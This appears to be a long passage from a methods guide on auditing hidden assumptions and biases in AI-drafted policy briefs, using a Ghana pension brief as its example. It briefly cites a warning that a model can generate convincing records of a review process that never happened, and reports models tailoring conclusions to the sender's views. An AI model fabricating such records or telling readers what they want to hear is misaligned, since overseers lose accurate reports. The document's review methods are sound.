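A loan decision is already a yes or a no, but a policy brief first has to be *coded*, or turned into categories or numbers. For the Ghana brief, the coding question could be "Is contributory insurance the main instrument?" As when comparing languages, researchers should fix the coding rule before reading the answers, and coders should not know which prompt produced each one. The rule also has to cover mixed proposals, for example by treating the instrument that would receive the most money as the main one.

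The table gives some details to vary and, for each, something that should stay the same.

| Detail | First version | Second version | What should stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who will read the brief | The finance minister | The minister for social protection | What the evidence supports |
| Who wrote to the minister | A retired teacher | A retired market trader | The main instrument |
| Tone of the request | Formal | Casual | The main instrument |
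| Where the minister will present the plan | Accra | Tamale | Who benefits |

Suppose a reviewer writes 200 requests about old age in Ghana that vary in wording, length and deadline, and makes a pair from each one. One version adds that the minister has just received a letter from a retired teacher, and the other says that it came from a retired market trader. A single letter is no evidence about what would suit the whole country. The reviewer gets these invented counts:

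| | Trader version: contributory insurance | Trader version: something else |
|---|---|---|
| **Teacher version: contributory insurance** | 130 | 30 |
| **Teacher version: something else** | 10 | 30 |

The teacher's letter flips 30 pairs towards contributory insurance and 10 away from it:

(30 − 10)² / (30 + 10) = 400 / 40 = 10

This gives a p-value of about 0.002. The effect is 10 percentage points, or (30 − 10) / 200, since 80 per cent of the teacher versions recommend contributory insurance, compared with 70 per cent of the trader versions.

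If this was one of 20 details tested, the threshold is 0.0025 and the result narrowly passes. If one of the 30 pairs had flipped the other way, the statistic would have been 8.1 and the p-value about 0.004, which is above the threshold.

The reviewer then reads the 40 flipped pairs and finds the letter mentioned in the brief, its assumptions list or the model's reasoning in 6 of them, or 15 per cent, so the influence counts as unstated. But this rate may be too low. Ten pairs flipped against the trend, presumably by chance, and about ten of the 30 that flipped with it were probably chance flips too. If all six mentions are among the remaining 20 flips, the rate for those is 30 per cent, which is the limit.

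The test shows that the letter mattered but not why. One plausible explanation is that mentioning a teacher makes payroll deductions seem natural, because teachers draw a monthly salary. If the flipped briefs support this, the assumption to examine is that the typical older person used to have an employer.

A result that misses the threshold is weak evidence that a detail has no effect. If one pair in five flips, as here, a test with 200 pairs would detect a real effect of about 12 points four times out of five at this threshold, but would detect a 10-point effect only slightly more than half the time.

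The full procedure is also a lot of work, because each detail needs 400 briefs. Testing 20 details takes 8,000 briefs, and a model would have to do most of the coding. A reviewer working by hand can test one detail with 20 pairs, but would need at least six flips to reach the ordinary threshold of 0.05, even if all of them go in the same direction.

### Changing the reader

Policy prompts often say who the brief is for. *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?* (2026) reports small tests using prompts like those officials might write. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group based in Germany and Switzerland, ran the tests alongside a review of government guidance on chatbots.

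In one test, a model answered two emails about a parliamentary hearing on AI regulation, one from the office of Saskia Esken of the centre-left SPD and the other from the office of Friedrich Merz of the centre-right CDU. Both emails asked what the evidence most strongly supported. The model told Esken's office that the case for strong regulation had better support, and told Merz's office that the case against sweeping regulation did. It stated medium confidence both times.

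These two conclusions can't both be right, even though a brief can reasonably stress different points for different readers. The cause of the reversal is less clear. In its email, Esken's office also said it worried about large companies entrenching their power, while Merz's office said it worried about the cost of complying with rules. The model may have responded to these concerns and not to the names.

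Four emails, with each politician expressing each worry, would separate the two explanations. If the conclusion matches the worry regardless of who sends it, the model is agreeing with the view in the email. If it depends on the sender's name instead, the model is adapting to what it associates with that politician. The first problem is easier to avoid, because an official can leave their own opinion out of the prompt.

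AlgorithmWatch says that similar changes sometimes had no effect, and that in some cases the model's response included a note that the prompt called for support of a particular view. The report gives no estimate of how often reversals occur.

### Changing the source

In another of AlgorithmWatch's tests, a model rated the strength of a short argument for nuclear power in Switzerland on a scale from 0 to 1. The same text scored 0.78 when the prompt attributed it to KOF, a university research institute, and 0.58 when the prompt attributed it to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which opposes nuclear power. The model's stated reason was that such a view was "highly implausible" coming from the foundation.

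AlgorithmWatch calls this *coherence bias*. Many people would instead conclude that an argument must be strong if it has persuaded an opponent. The model stated the source's influence here, but someone who saw only one of the ratings would not know how much the source had changed it.

For *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026), Loi, who co-wrote the AlgorithmWatch report, ran 26 evaluations of this kind with Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. One weakness is that the model normally rated the same text under several source names in a single conversation, so each rating could depend on the earlier ones. In eight runs, the ratings didn't change at all. In another, the model did treat an unexpected source as a sign of a strong argument. Its rating of an argument for reforming Germany's limit on public borrowing rose from 0.65 to 0.75 when the prompt named Christian Lindner, a politician known for defending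 strict budgets, as the source.

A follow-up study by Loi requested each rating in a separate conversation and collected 2,976 ratings of six texts. The table shows how OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol rated two arguments about American AI policy when the prompt named either the anti-war group CODEPINK or the College Republicans.

| Argument | CODEPINK | College Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| National security | 0.359 | 0.639 |
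| Civil rights | 0.742 | 0.721 |

The source made a large difference to the first argument's rating and almost none to the second's. A general preference for the College Republicans would have raised both ratings. A reviewer therefore can't assume that a source's effect on one text will hold for others. The effect also varies between models and was small in GPT-4o.

The follow-up had no version without a source, so its results don't show whether CODEPINK lowered the first rating or the College Republicans raised it. Germani and Spitale (2025) included a version without a source in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*. Loi describes a case from their study in which agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence was 85 per cent with no source and 0 per cent when the prompt attributed it to "a person from China".

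Other labels matter much less. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026) reports how models rated an answer when the prompt said they had written it and when it named another assistant as the author. Models rated their "own" answers about 0.1 points higher on a scale from 1 to 7, which is less than 2 per cent of the scale, while the gap for the national security argument was 28 per cent. They also corrected every wrong answer in the comparison, whichever label it had.

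A source effect is not always a mistake. Loi argues that when readers can't check a claim themselves, who made it is useful evidence. He criticizes models for conflating whether the source would have said this, whether the source is credible, and whether the argument is strong. A reviewer can ask for a separate answer to each question. In a pension brief, a reader can reasonably trust a statistical office's wage figures more than a lobby group's, but an argument about who should pay is equally good whoever makes it.

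### Swapping countries

The largest test on free text, *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026), uses 61 hypothetical scenarios of war crimes and other violations of international law, such as an army bombing a block of flats to kill one suspected militant. It swaps the attacking country with the country under attack and leaves everything else the same. Seven open models answered 5,600 pairs of prompts that asked them to classify the act under international law, rate its severity, defend the attacker or argue for the other side.

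Claude Opus 4.5 coded the answers. It compared the two answers in each pair and scored the difference from 0 to 3 on each of five dimensions:

- loaded or neutral wording;
- how serious the act seems;
- the depth of the arguments;
- the legal standards applied;
- who bears responsibility.

The total therefore runs from 0 to 15. Claude scored each pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped, and gave the same total for only 44 per cent of pairs, so the researchers averaged the two totals. Two people also scored 50 pairs without seeing Claude's scores. Their agreement with each other was 0.75 (weighted kappa), and Claude's agreement with them was 0.50. Half of these pairs were deliberately hard cases. On the other half, which the researchers chose at random, Claude's agreement with the two people was 0.69.

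All seven models treated countries in conflict or tension less evenly than the controls, which were fictional countries and real ones without recent conflicts. But any two long answers differ somewhat, so the researchers also measured the effect of changing only the opening line, from "Consider the following scenario" to "Please consider the following scenario". The table gives the average scores for a sample of the prompts.

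| Change to the prompt | Countries in conflict or tension | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Opening line only | 2.54 | 2.25 |
| Countries swapped | 3.78 | 2.82 |

For countries in conflict or tension, about two-thirds of the difference appeared without any swap. The swap added 1.24 points, compared with 0.57 for the controls. It roughly doubled the differences in loaded wording, from 0.30 to 0.62. The depth of the arguments varied almost as much when only the opening line changed as it did with the swap.

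A reviewer who compares two briefs by how different they look needs the same kind of baseline. The simplest way to get one is to send the same prompt twice, or with a trivial rewording, and score those differences too. McNemar's test is less vulnerable to chance variation because it uses the direction of the flips. In the Ghana example, identical prompts might also produce 40 flips, but they would usually split fairly evenly between the two directions. With only one pair of answers, such as the two replies about AI regulation, neither method can rule out chance.

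The results of whole audits vary too. Arcuschin and colleagues repeated their loan audit of one model five times with different random settings. They found a gender effect every time but an ethnicity effect only twice. No effect changed direction between repeats, so a detected influence is more trustworthy than a finding of no influence.

### Unrealistic edits and missing ideas

Some swaps make a scenario less believable. In more than a fifth of the pairs about countries in conflict or tension, one of the Qwen models rejected only one version of the scenario, for instance by saying the events were false. Telling it to accept the stated facts reduced its average score by about 1.1 points. Abboud and colleagues therefore think that part of the unequal treatment comes from how plausible each version seems, rather than from a preference for one country. Someone who asked about one version would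 still get a different analysis from someone who asked about the other.

Many details are also hard to change on their own. Arcuschin and colleagues discarded 42 per cent of the proposed details because editing them changed too many other things. For example, shortening a CV also removed achievements, and replacing an elite university with a community college often changed the type of degree. Some of the edits they kept still produced odd texts, such as an application from a Hindu named Miguel Garcia.

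The equivalent mistake with the Ghana prompt would be to replace "Ghana" with "Germany" and treat every difference in the response as bias. The two countries differ in how many workers have employers, what the tax system can collect and which pension laws already exist, so the recommendation ought to differ too. It is safer to vary details that a real request could contain and that don't affect the right answer.

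Like a checklist, the method misses any detail that no person or model suggests, as Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge. The model they used to propose details saw only the inputs, so it would probably not suggest household size for the Ghana prompt. They asked it what a "malicious or biased human" might use, which directs it towards familiar prejudices such as race and gender. People can also suggest details. For example, a woman who looks after her father might suggest varying whether the pensioner in the prompt lives alone or with a daughter.

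### Defaults that both versions share

The method's main limit, which it shares with comparing languages, is that it misses any default that is the same in both members of a pair. In the invented Ghana results, both versions recommended contributory insurance in 130 of the 200 pairs, and McNemar's test does not use those pairs. If all 400 briefs had recommended it, there would have been no flips to count, even though every brief would have relied on the payroll assumption.

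A reviewer can also reveal some of these defaults by changing a fact that should affect the answer, rather than a detail that shouldn't, and looking for answers that stay the same. *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models* (Ong, 2026) did this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two prisoners each choose to cooperate or defect. Normally, both get one year in prison if they cooperate and three years if they defect. Ong swapped the two words throughout the rules, so that mutual defection led to the one-year sentences. A model that followed the rules should have switched its choice as well.

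When the prompt named the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4o and the open model Mistral-Nemo cooperated in the first round of every run, under both sets of rules. Examples of their reasoning cited a famous strategy that begins by cooperating. Ong then removed the prison story and called the choices X (cooperate) and Y (defect). With reasoning, GPT-4o chose Y in 5 per cent of runs under the normal rules and in all runs under the swapped rules. The familiar name apparently led both models to ignore the rules in the prompt. Each condition had only 20 runs, and both models date from 2024, so newer models may well respond to the swap.

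For the Ghana brief, a reviewer could write two versions of the prompt, one stating that nine in ten workers have an employer and the other that three in ten do. If the model recommends payroll deductions in both, it is relying on a default that the facts in the prompt don't change. If it switches to a tax-funded pension in the second version, it can use the fact when the prompt states it. This doesn't show that it would consider informal work when the prompt leaves it out, as the original prompt did. The reviewer also has to suspect the payroll assumption before writing such a pair.

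## Correcting the analysis and having it reviewed

Changing one sentence does not remove the payroll assumption from the Ghana brief, which relies on regular wages in at least four places: the 2 per cent deduction, the pension worth half of final salary, the visits by labour inspectors, and the declared assumption that nine in ten employers pay on time. An editor who replaces "each worker's monthly pay" with "each worker's income" leaves the other three in place. It is usually safer to correct the prompt, have the model write the brief again, and search the new version for hidden assumptions too.

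### Corrections to the prompt

The cheapest remedy is to state whatever the model had to guess. For the Ghana brief, that includes who belongs to a household, how people earn and what "support" covers. A corrected prompt could read:

> Write a short brief for Ghana's social protection ministry on support for people aged 60 and over. More than two-thirds of employed people are in vulnerable employment, and most of them have no employer. Treat everyone who shares food and money as one household. Support can mean money, care or both. Compare a contributory scheme, a tax-funded pension and payments to carers before recommending anything.

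There is some evidence that local context of this kind changes what a model suggests. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) report that while preparing an autocomplete experiment, they noticed that GPT-4o suggested Western foods and festivals by default but switched to Indian ones when the existing text gave an Indian context.

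These additions are choices too. A son who works in Accra and sends money home every month doesn't share his mother's food, so the new definition may leave him out of her household. The author should therefore add the definition to the assumptions list.

#### Asking first, or stating the scope

A user who doesn't know what the prompt leaves out can tell the model, "Before you write, ask me up to four questions whose answers would change your recommendation." Clarifying questions worked very well in Yan and colleagues' image tasks. Limiting the number of questions helps keep out trivial ones.

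Developers' published rules for their models leave much to the model's judgement. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to look for the most plausible reading of a request, to seek clarification when the ambiguity is genuine, and to be wary of flattening the world's diversity. Under the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, models should weigh the downsides of a wrong guess against those of asking. They should usually attempt the task and mention what further information would help. On moral questions, they should generally describe the relevant laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking a side.

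Under either set of rules, a model could reasonably answer the one-sentence Ghana prompt without asking clarifying questions, since nothing in it looks ambiguous. A user who wants such questions should ask for them.

When nobody is available to answer its questions, the model can begin with a statement of scope, as Wang and Suresh recommend for questions that name no country. For the Ghana brief, the statement might read, "This brief covers cash income for people who worked for an employer. It does not cover care, or people who worked for themselves." A minister's adviser would quickly see the problem. The model may describe its own text wrongly, so somebody still has to compare the statement with the brief.

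#### Rival statements of the problem

It takes a little longer to ask for several accounts of what is wrong before asking for any remedy. The request should require each account to have a different cause, or the model may rephrase one idea several times. For old age in Ghana, the answers might include:

- Most older people earned too little, too irregularly, to save. (Remedy: a tax-funded pension.)
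- Daughters give up paid work to look after their parents. (Remedy: payments to carers, or day centres.)
- One serious illness can use up a family's savings. (Remedy: cheaper treatment.)
- Traders who could save have nowhere safe to put small amounts. (Remedy: a savings scheme that works by phone.)

All four are guesses until somebody checks them. The user can then develop each one in a separate conversation. In *Assumption Harvesting*, Frank Cheng (2026) teaches this as "branching", because otherwise the first line of thought in a conversation tends to become the default for everything after it.

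#### Local documents

Supplying documents takes the most work, since someone has to find the pension law, the latest household survey and the ministry's budget. It makes the most sense for country-specific details, where Lucau and Voicu found models weakest, although they didn't test whether supplying documents helps.

A document in the prompt may also have little effect on the answer. Models in Ong's experiment followed the familiar story of the prisoner's dilemma even when the prompt changed the rules. The user should therefore ask which recommendation depends on which page, and check a few of those pages. The documents also contain assumptions. A pension fund's annual report, for example, describes its members in detail and may barely mention the people who never joined.

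### Answering from a named culture

A user can also tell the model to answer as a person from a particular country, a technique known as *cultural prompting*. Tao and colleagues tested it in 2024 on versions of GPT. With GPT-4 and its immediate successors, it brought answers closer to local survey results for 71 to 81 per cent of countries and territories, but didn't help for the rest.

In *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, Eren, Michalak and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on five open models. They asked the models ten survey questions and measured the distance between each model's answers and each country's on the two-axis map of values described earlier. The cultural prompt added a sentence such as "You are a citizen of Jordan."

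They also had a program search for better wording:

1. A language model proposes several versions of the instruction.
2. The model under test answers the survey questions with each version, once for every country in a training group.
3. The program calculates the average distance between these answers and the survey results.
4. It keeps the version with the smallest average distance, and the researchers test that version on countries outside the training group.

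The table shows the average distances, where smaller is closer. The last column is for the search that worked best overall.

| Model | No country named | Country named | Optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.217 | 0.973 | 1.350 |
| Llama 4 | 2.819 | 2.006 | 0.818 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.085 | 2.008 | 1.499 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.789 | 1.688 | 1.369 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.153 | 1.778 | 1.364 |

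Naming the country reduced the distance by 29 to 56 per cent. Optimising the prompt reduced it further for four of the five models, but for Llama 3.3 the plain sentence worked better. Optimisation also needs a capable model to propose the wording. When a very small model proposed it, the resulting prompts were worse than the plain sentence for three of the five models.

The benefit also varied by country. For GPT-OSS 120B, the optimised prompt reduced the distance between the model's answers and Jordanian ones by 4.289, but reduced the distance from American ones by only 0.142, mainly because the model's default answers were already fairly close to American ones.

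Eren and colleagues caution that a smaller distance on ten multiple-choice questions may not carry over to policy analysis. They also caution that some prompts improved the average match but worsened it for particular countries. All their tests were in English. Khan and colleagues showed that changing the format easily shifts survey answers, so the figures are better evidence that naming a country has an effect than that the effect is correct.

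When a model writes freely, naming a culture can produce a stereotype. In *Metaphors We Compute By*, Chang, Qu and Li (2026) asked Gemini 3 Flash to complete sentences such as "Death is like ..." with a metaphor. They tested five concepts, each with five different countries and with no country named, and ran each combination 20 times, for 600 metaphors in total. They instructed the model to avoid clichés and shallow stereotypes, but 17 of the 20 Indian metaphors for death described a clay pot that breaks and releases the air inside into the sky, and most of the Chinese ones described a leaf falling back to its roots.

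Both images come from real traditions, but people in India have more than one way of thinking about death. A reader who saw only one answer could not tell that the other 16 were nearly identical. The repetition depended on the subject. Indian metaphors for success, for example, ranged from stepwells to musical training.

Chang and colleagues measured variety as the average distance between the 20 metaphors in a set, using numerical representations of their meaning. For "family", the score was 0.171 when the prompt named no country and between 0.110 and 0.134 when it named one, including the United States. A more specific prompt naturally reduces variety somewhat. The study covers one model and one kind of creative writing, and Chang and colleagues didn't ask people from the five countries what they thought of the results.

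A brief written "from a Ghanaian point of view" could have the same fault, with a wise elder and a large, generous family in every version. The instruction also implies that Ghana has one point of view, although a retired teacher in Accra and a farmer near Tamale may want different things. Cultural prompting is useful for producing alternatives to show people who live there, but it shouldn't replace asking them what they want.

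### Who should read the brief

Some readers should know how things work locally, such as a district pension officer or a researcher who has run household surveys. Others should be people the policy would affect, including some it might leave out. For the Ghana brief, these would be a market trader, someone who looks after a parent, and an older person with no children nearby. People like these may be reluctant to contradict a ministry, so it helps if the person asking doesn't work for it and speaks their language.

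Readers should answer a few questions before they see the brief:

- What do the older people you know live on?
- Who helps them when they are ill?
- What would you change first?

Afterwards, the reviewer can ask about the text:

- Does anyone in this brief live like you or people you know?
- What would have to be true in your town for the plan to work?
- What would make it fail?
- What did you expect to read about that isn't there?

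The assumptions list should come last, because someone who has seen it may check its entries and go no further.

Frank Cheng's workshop offers a little evidence that readers need this kind of prompting. Eight people in Taipei took part, in two groups of four, for seven hours over two sessions. In interviews beforehand, none of them described systematically checking a model's answers for assumptions. But when a model listed the assumptions behind a project proposal it had just written, participants could often pick out the fragile ones, such as those about who the audience was or how much money was available.

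The workshop then taught a four-step routine. The user asks the model what its answer assumes, marks whatever doesn't fit their situation, asks about any assumption they don't understand, and answers the questions that matter most to them. Some participants said afterwards that they read fluent answers more sceptically. They had chosen to attend, and they volunteered these comments to the person who designed and taught the course. Nobody measured whether they got better at finding assumptions.

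If judging assumptions is easier than finding them, a reviewer can learn a lot by showing a trader the working list after she has answered the open questions.

Readers will sometimes disagree. Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Evaluative Misalignment in LLM-Supported Policy Analysis*, describe two cases from their own work in which human evaluators disagreed and plausible or high-scoring outputs could still miss the context. The reviewer should therefore record who objected and why.

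### Whether readers notice a model's framing

Most of the relevant experiments involve people who write with a model's help, as many analysts do. In the main part of their study, Agarwal and colleagues had 60 Indians and 58 Americans write four short texts in English. Three were about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and the fourth was an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. Some participants wrote alone, and others received suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed.

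Indian and American texts became more alike with suggestions, as their average similarity rose from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale where 1 is the maximum. Most of the change was in the Indian texts. A program that guessed the writer's country was right 90.6 per cent of the time for unaided texts and 83.5 per cent for assisted ones. For the leave email, which didn't call for mentioning national foods or festivals, its accuracy fell from 82.9 to 60 per cent. Corrected grammar doesn't explain the change, because suggestions reduced errors by a similar amount in both groups.

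The Indian writers did reject suggestions that were obviously wrong for them. The first public figure the model offered was almost always Western and never matched the writer's final choice. But they accepted vaguer wording. People who wrote about Diwali without the model mentioned worshipping the goddess Laxmi or lighting earthen lamps, while assisted texts tended to mention family gatherings, sweets and happiness. A fact-checker would pass the assisted texts because nothing in them is false. Similarly, an official in Accra would probably correct a reference to the wrong pension law but might well leave "the typical household" unchanged.

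In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how an assistant's suggestions influence what people write. They interviewed 19 people while replaying recordings of them writing about social media with an assistant that favoured one side, and analysed 1,291 further sessions. Writers often began judging a suggestion before they had worked out their own view, then changed its wording but kept its idea. One participant deleted "overall" from "overall, social media is good for society" and went on arguing within the same frame. Another said of the edited text, "It's the same ideas, but just written differently." People who disliked a suggestion sometimes wrote a reply to it, so the assistant still chose the topic. Participants generally felt in control because they could reject any suggestion, though they had no say over which ideas were suggested.

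The assistant was based on GPT-3, an old model, and the researchers had made it biased on purpose. An ordinary model's framing is usually less one-sided, which could make it weaker or just harder to notice.

Such assistants can also change what people think. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) showed this with 1,506 participants. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) confirmed it in two experiments with 2,582 people, most of whom noticed neither the bias nor its effect on them. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that opinions on standardised tests moved by nearly half a point on a five-point scale in the first experiment. Opinions moved even among the roughly 30 per cent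 of users who accepted none of the suggested words.

In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants about the bias before they wrote and others afterwards, but their opinions shifted as much as they did without a warning. A label such as "AI helped to draft this brief" is therefore unlikely to protect readers by itself.

However, people who read the same arguments as a fixed list changed their views less than those who wrote with the assistant. A reviewer who reads a finished brief may likewise absorb less of its framing than the analyst who wrote it with a model, although none of these experiments tested reviewers. This is a good reason for someone other than the analyst to do the review. Analysts can also protect themselves to some extent by writing half a page on the problem and the main options before they open the chatbot. None of these studies tested that remedy, but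 it addresses a problem that Bhat and colleagues describe, which is that people see a suggestion before they have an idea of their own.

### What governments ask of officials

Officials already use chatbots for this kind of work. AlgorithmWatch reviewed Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom and found both commercial products and tools that governments had built for research, summaries and drafting. Redbox, built by the British government, had more than 6,000 users and handled 30,000 messages a week in the summer of 2025. By October the government was closing it down, partly because departments could use Microsoft's Copilot instead.

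Much less is known about what officials type. A freedom of information request produced seven prompts from Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary. In one, he asked why small and medium-sized businesses in the UK were "so slow" to adopt AI, which presupposes that they are. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told a newspaper that he often spends an hour or two a day using a chatbot to structure his thoughts, but his ministry told AlgorithmWatch that he had not used one in his capacity as minister.

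Failure to disclose AI use has also caused trouble. According to a 2026 Bundestag paper, Wildberger's ministry had not told newspapers about the use of AI in his guest articles. The *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, which doesn't publish original articles containing AI-generated text, removed one from its website.

Official guidance mostly concerns accuracy, security and responsibility. The UK Government's *AI Playbook* requires "meaningful human control at the right stages" and has officials review and validate model output. The Scottish Government's *Principles for using AI* adds that outputs should be appropriate for the people affected, which comes closer to addressing hidden assumptions.

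The German digital ministry (BMDS) publishes guidelines for federal authorities, the *Leitlinien für den Einsatz Künstlicher Intelligenz in der Bundesverwaltung*. According to AlgorithmWatch, the guidelines require traceable results and human oversight, but let each authority decide which steps can use AI without losing traceability. They also advise officials to try several prompts for the same task. The federal government's position on binding rules, given in another Bundestag (2026) paper, is that AI in the administration operates under existing law.

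Outside government, Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha (2026) of Stellenbosch University in South Africa propose five principles in *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models in policymaking*.

| Principle | What policymakers should do | In the Ghana brief |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Decide what the model is for, and stay able to do the work without it | An analyst defines the problem before the model drafts anything |
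| Rigour | Check its output against original sources | Look up who pays into the present pension scheme |
| Accountability | Name a person who answers for each decision | One analyst signs the recommendation |
| Fairness | At each stage, identify who or what the model under-represents, and add other sources | Ask traders and carers |
| Transparency | Disclose more as the model's role moves from wording to substance | State that the model chose the policy instrument |

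The fairness principle is the most useful one here because it makes looking for people who have been left out a separate task. It doesn't explain how to identify them, and Fourie and colleagues present no test of whether the principles improve policies. They follow their own advice on disclosure by stating that a model wrote the first draft of their summary table.

### The complaint about "human oversight"

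AlgorithmWatch objects that governments tell officials to oversee AI without explaining what that involves. Someone who skims a brief and approves it has technically put a "human in the loop". An instruction to validate the output also assumes that the official can tell which choices the model made. AlgorithmWatch wants guidance that specifies what to record (prompts, outputs, changes or reasons) and how to detect problems that no individual can see, such as many officials receiving the same skewed answer. It is working on three principles of its own:

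- treat every output as a first draft that reflects choices the official didn't make;
- show how the official challenged or accepted those choices;
- have the organisation record and discuss its experiences together.

The complaint is largely justified. An official could validate every figure in the Ghana brief, sign it off and comply with the guidance, and the plan would still include no way to collect most of its money. The Swiss government's AI centre goes further than most by expecting officials to be able to justify any decision they base on a model's results, but that expectation doesn't specify what a good justification would contain.

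Checks take time, and officials use chatbots to save time. AlgorithmWatch anticipates this objection and answers that some friction is a necessary part of democracy. That is true of decisions about pensions, but it won't persuade a team with a deadline tomorrow, so how long the checks take matters.

AI sometimes saves less time than it seems to. In sessions analysed by Bhat and colleagues, people took about 31 per cent of their text from the assistant but finished only about 7.5 per cent sooner, partly because they had to read its suggestions. Writers in the study by Agarwal and colleagues finished 30 to 35 per cent sooner. Suppose a model saves an analyst two working days, or 16 hours, on a pension brief. If six readers spend an hour each and the analyst needs three hours to organise the review, the review takes nine of those 16 hours, which is a large share of the saving but small compared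 with the cost of a national scheme that can't enrol most workers.

Most chatbot use doesn't justify nine hours. In another prompt, Kyle asked which podcasts he should appear on, and a wrong answer would do little harm. A sensible rule is to match the amount of review to the text's possible consequences. A summary for a colleague needs a quick comparison with its source, while a recommendation that affects millions of people needs outside readers.

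Record-keeping also risks creating paperwork that nobody uses, as AlgorithmWatch acknowledges. Loi (2025), in *The Journal of Prompt Engineered (Moral) Philosophy*, sets a standard for records of AI use in ethics research that also suits policy work. An outsider should be able to tell from the record where human judgement came in, how the work changed, and whether the author understood and endorsed the result. A single page can meet this standard even when a long log of prompts may not.

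Loi also warns that a model can generate convincing records of a process that never happened. Keeping the readers' own notes makes such records harder to fake. It also helps to look back over a year of records to see how often reviews changed a brief. If they almost never did, either the briefs were very good or the reviews were a formality.

### A review record for the Ghana brief

The following record fits on one page. The people and their comments are invented.

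| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
| Decision | Which form of old-age support the ministry should cost in detail |
| Person who answers for it | Ama Mensah, policy analyst |
| What the models did | One model wrote version 1 from a single sentence and version 2 from a corrected prompt. Another searched both for assumptions. The project folder contains the prompts, dates and model versions. |
| Choices the model made in version 1 | Payroll deductions; a household of two parents and their children; independent living as the goal; contributory insurance; the state as provider |
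| What Mensah changed | Removed payroll deductions. Added a voluntary scheme for traders, a small tax-funded pension and payments to carers, with a comparison of cost and reach. |
| Assumptions that remain, now declared | Traders will keep paying when no employer deducts the money. Social protection keeps its share of spending. The state provides most of the money. |
| Readers | A pension officer in Accra, a market trader in Kumasi, a woman in Tamale who looks after her father, a retired farmer, a nurse and the treasurer of a savings group. All answered three questions before they saw the brief. |
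| What they added | The trader: many older people can't prove their age. The farmer: the nearest payment office is a day's journey away. The nurse and the treasurer, who read last, added nothing that would change the plan. |
| Changes after the review | Community leaders can confirm a person's age. People can receive payments by phone. |
| Still in dispute | The pension officer wants to help older people keep their own homes. The carer and the farmer would rather have help to live with relatives. The brief presents both views to the minister. |
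| Not checked | Nobody ran the prompt in Twi. No reader was an older person without children. |
| Time | Nine hours, including the readers' time |
| Look again if | Fewer than half of the traders who joined are still paying after a year |
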